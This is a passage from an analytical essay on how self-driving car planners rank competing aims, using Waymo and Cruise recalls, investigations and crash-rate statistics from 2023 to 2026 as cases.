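| Drive on | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The car waits under the old forecast, so nobody notices that the weights are wrong. The new forecast makes waiting seem to obstruct the bus, so the car drives on. If staying stopped had strict priority, the car would wait under either forecast, as long as it recognised the bus's signals.

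Waymo's remedy was to update the software so that it no longer puts getting out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus with its signals on. This is good evidence that the order of aims matters on real roads, and that a strict order can make some forecasting errors harmless. It doesn't show that Waymo uses a lexicographic order, because engineers could just as well say that a system "prioritises" the wrong aim when one weight is too large or when a network has learned the wrong behaviour.

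By 17 November 2025 the new software was in all 3,067 affected cars. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for the behaviour and no collisions. But its cars went on passing school buses, and in at least one case the problem was a remote assistant's wrong answer, not the ranking. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport-accident investigator, describes this case, which happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

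The software may have ranked its aims perfectly that morning. If it accepted the answer, the school-bus rule no longer applied, so driving on broke nothing. (Human drivers set a low standard here. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop.)

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March. That suggests some improvement, although schools close for the summer and police don't see every violation.

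From the start, Waymo could have prevented these violations by not driving at pick-up and drop-off times, which is simpler than changing the ranking or the recognition. A letter about the Austin incidents had requested this, and before the recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would do so.

### When both dangers concern safety

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A month earlier, six cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp-closure signs without recognising them, which was a failure of perception alone.

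Putting safety first settles conflicts between safety and other aims, but it doesn't help when both options are dangerous. Suppose a car doing 65 mph finds a lorry tyre in its lane, and the coned-off lane beside it looks empty. If staying out of closed lanes ranks above avoiding debris, the car brakes and perhaps hits the tyre. If the order is reversed, it swerves into a lane where a worker may step out from behind a parked truck. An engineer could avoid ranking the two rules by scoring both options on expected harm to people, but the car would then need a good estimate of the chance that a worker is hidden there.

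To fix the problem, Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also gave its remote assistants more ways to intervene. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight entries between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which led to a collision. The last three cars drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. A day later, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly on the shoulder before they blocked it.

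California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, its second such halt of the year. Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars and was still working on a permanent remedy in late November, so for now it is keeping the cars off freeways. The June update had changed both the priorities and the recognition, so outsiders cannot tell which fell short.

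### Detecting a hazard and responding badly

A car can detect a danger and still choose a poor response. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

Slowing down looks like a compromise between stopping and driving on. Weighted sums often produce such compromises, but a ranking with a threshold could also produce this one if the software's estimate of the chance that the water was too deep was below the limit. In either case, slowing down is a poor compromise because it doesn't keep the car out of deep water. Waymo's interim remedy again restricted where and when its cars drive, using weather controls and map changes.

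One of the two November recalls concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Such cases are difficult for any ranking of rules because an instruction to wait stays valid when a passing van hides the officer who gave it. If a planner scores obedience only to people its sensors can currently see, it stops counting movement as a violation once the officer is hidden, and even a top-ranked rule can't keep the car from moving.

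The most serious case involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise explained in its recall filing that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact.

After a side impact, leaving the traffic lane is often safer than stopping in it, so a planner that put safety strictly first might well have pulled over too. But a person was under the car, so the safe action was to stay still. The car moved because the software misidentified the crash and applied a standard response that suited most crashes but not this one. Planners that keep a verified manoeuvre in reserve also depend on a correct description of the scene. Cruise lost its permits for deployment and driverless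 testing, according to a paper for the California State Assembly.

### Caution has costs for other people

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions. In a post about the outage, Waymo wrote that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm before it goes. So many cars sent requests at once that some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

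A queue like this grows quickly. If the remote team can answer 20 requests a minute but receives 30, then after half an hour 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one must wait at its junction for 15 minutes.

A planner that puts safety strictly first would accept that wait, however long it lasted. Its scores for a single car would also omit most of the harm, such as the delay to an ambulance three streets back. Waymo said the confirmations were a precaution from its early deployment and that it was adapting them to its current scale.

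San Francisco's fire department had already told state regulators in August 2023 that it had logged more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. California's updated rules allow officials to close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Cars already inside must leave, and a company whose cars break the order may have its permit restricted or suspended.

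Waymo's features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles address the same problem, but they also caused its cars to pass the school buses. Avoiding obstruction can therefore conflict with avoiding danger, and a ranking has to specify which takes precedence in each kind of scene.

A cautious car may also be hit from behind more often if it brakes without an obvious reason. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted crashes into 11 types, including rear-end crashes, and found none in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than human drivers. Hesitant braking could still cause some extra rear-end crashes, because other differences between the cars and human drivers could offset them.

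Waymo has made its cars more assertive. After observing them in San Francisco, The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that they had begun to drive like New York taxi drivers. A Waymo manager said the change was necessary to operate at scale in the city's traffic.

This can arguably make driving safer. A car that turns across a 12-metre carriageway at 2 m/s spends six seconds in the path of oncoming traffic. Turning at 4 m/s halves the time in which an inattentive driver could hit it. Other drivers can also predict a car more easily if it goes when it has a gap than if it repeatedly starts and stops. This is consistent with putting safety first, because a planner that ranks collision risk at the top should choose the quicker turn, as long as its forecasts include how others will react.

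Assertive driving can also mean accepting a smaller gap to save time, which a strict ranking forbids when the added risk exceeds its tolerance. When a car merges promptly, passengers and others outside the company cannot tell whether the software judged this to be the safest option or gave up some safety to save time.

A crash in Santa Monica shows how hard it is to say what speed is cautious enough. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school, and Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. Waymo says the child ran out from behind an SUV and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If Waymo is right, the car responded very well once it saw the child. Whether 17 mph was too fast there is a separate question, which depends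 on how much risk from unseen pedestrians the software treats as acceptable.

### Crash rates on public roads

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). The company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Rivers.

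Waymo compares its cars' rate of injury crashes per mile with that of human drivers. It counts the crashes in which anyone reports an injury, whoever caused them, and divides by the distance its cars drove without a human at the wheel. It estimates the human rate from crash records in the same cities, and adjusts that rate because its cars drive more on some streets than on others. Counting crashes regardless of fault avoids arguments about blame. It also makes the reduction more impressive, because the count includes crashes Waymo's cars could do little to prevent.

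The human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The result therefore shows that Waymo's cars do much better than the mix of drivers on the road, but it isn't a direct comparison with the careful and competent driver in British law and the UN draft. The evidence is also weaker for deaths than for injuries. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few to measure a reduction precisely.

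Crash rates also leave out most of the failures described above. None of the 12 cited school-bus passes or the 11 closed-lane entries that autumn ended in a collision, so they don't affect the 82%. A fleet can have very few injury crashes and still break rules that the public expects to be near the top of the priority list. California acted on the danger to road workers without waiting for a crash.

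None of this improvement can be credited to a strict ranking, because Waymo has not published the objective its planner uses, and the 82% reflects every difference between its service and human driving. Its cars see in all directions, are never impaired by alcohol, get help from remote assistants, and stay off roads the company considers too risky. Suppose that 60 of every 100 injury crashes human drivers have involve drink, distraction or speeding. A self-driving car that avoids all three could avoid most of those 60 crashes whether its planner used a strict ranking or a weighted sum.

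Isolating the effect of the ranking would require two fleets with the same sensors, predictions and routes, one using a strict order and the other using weights. If each fleet had about one injury crash per million miles and the ranking prevented a tenth of them, each fleet would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles, with roughly 1,500 crashes, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is more than five times the distance in Waymo's analysis. A simulator could be much faster, but its result would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers and pedestrians reacted to the car.
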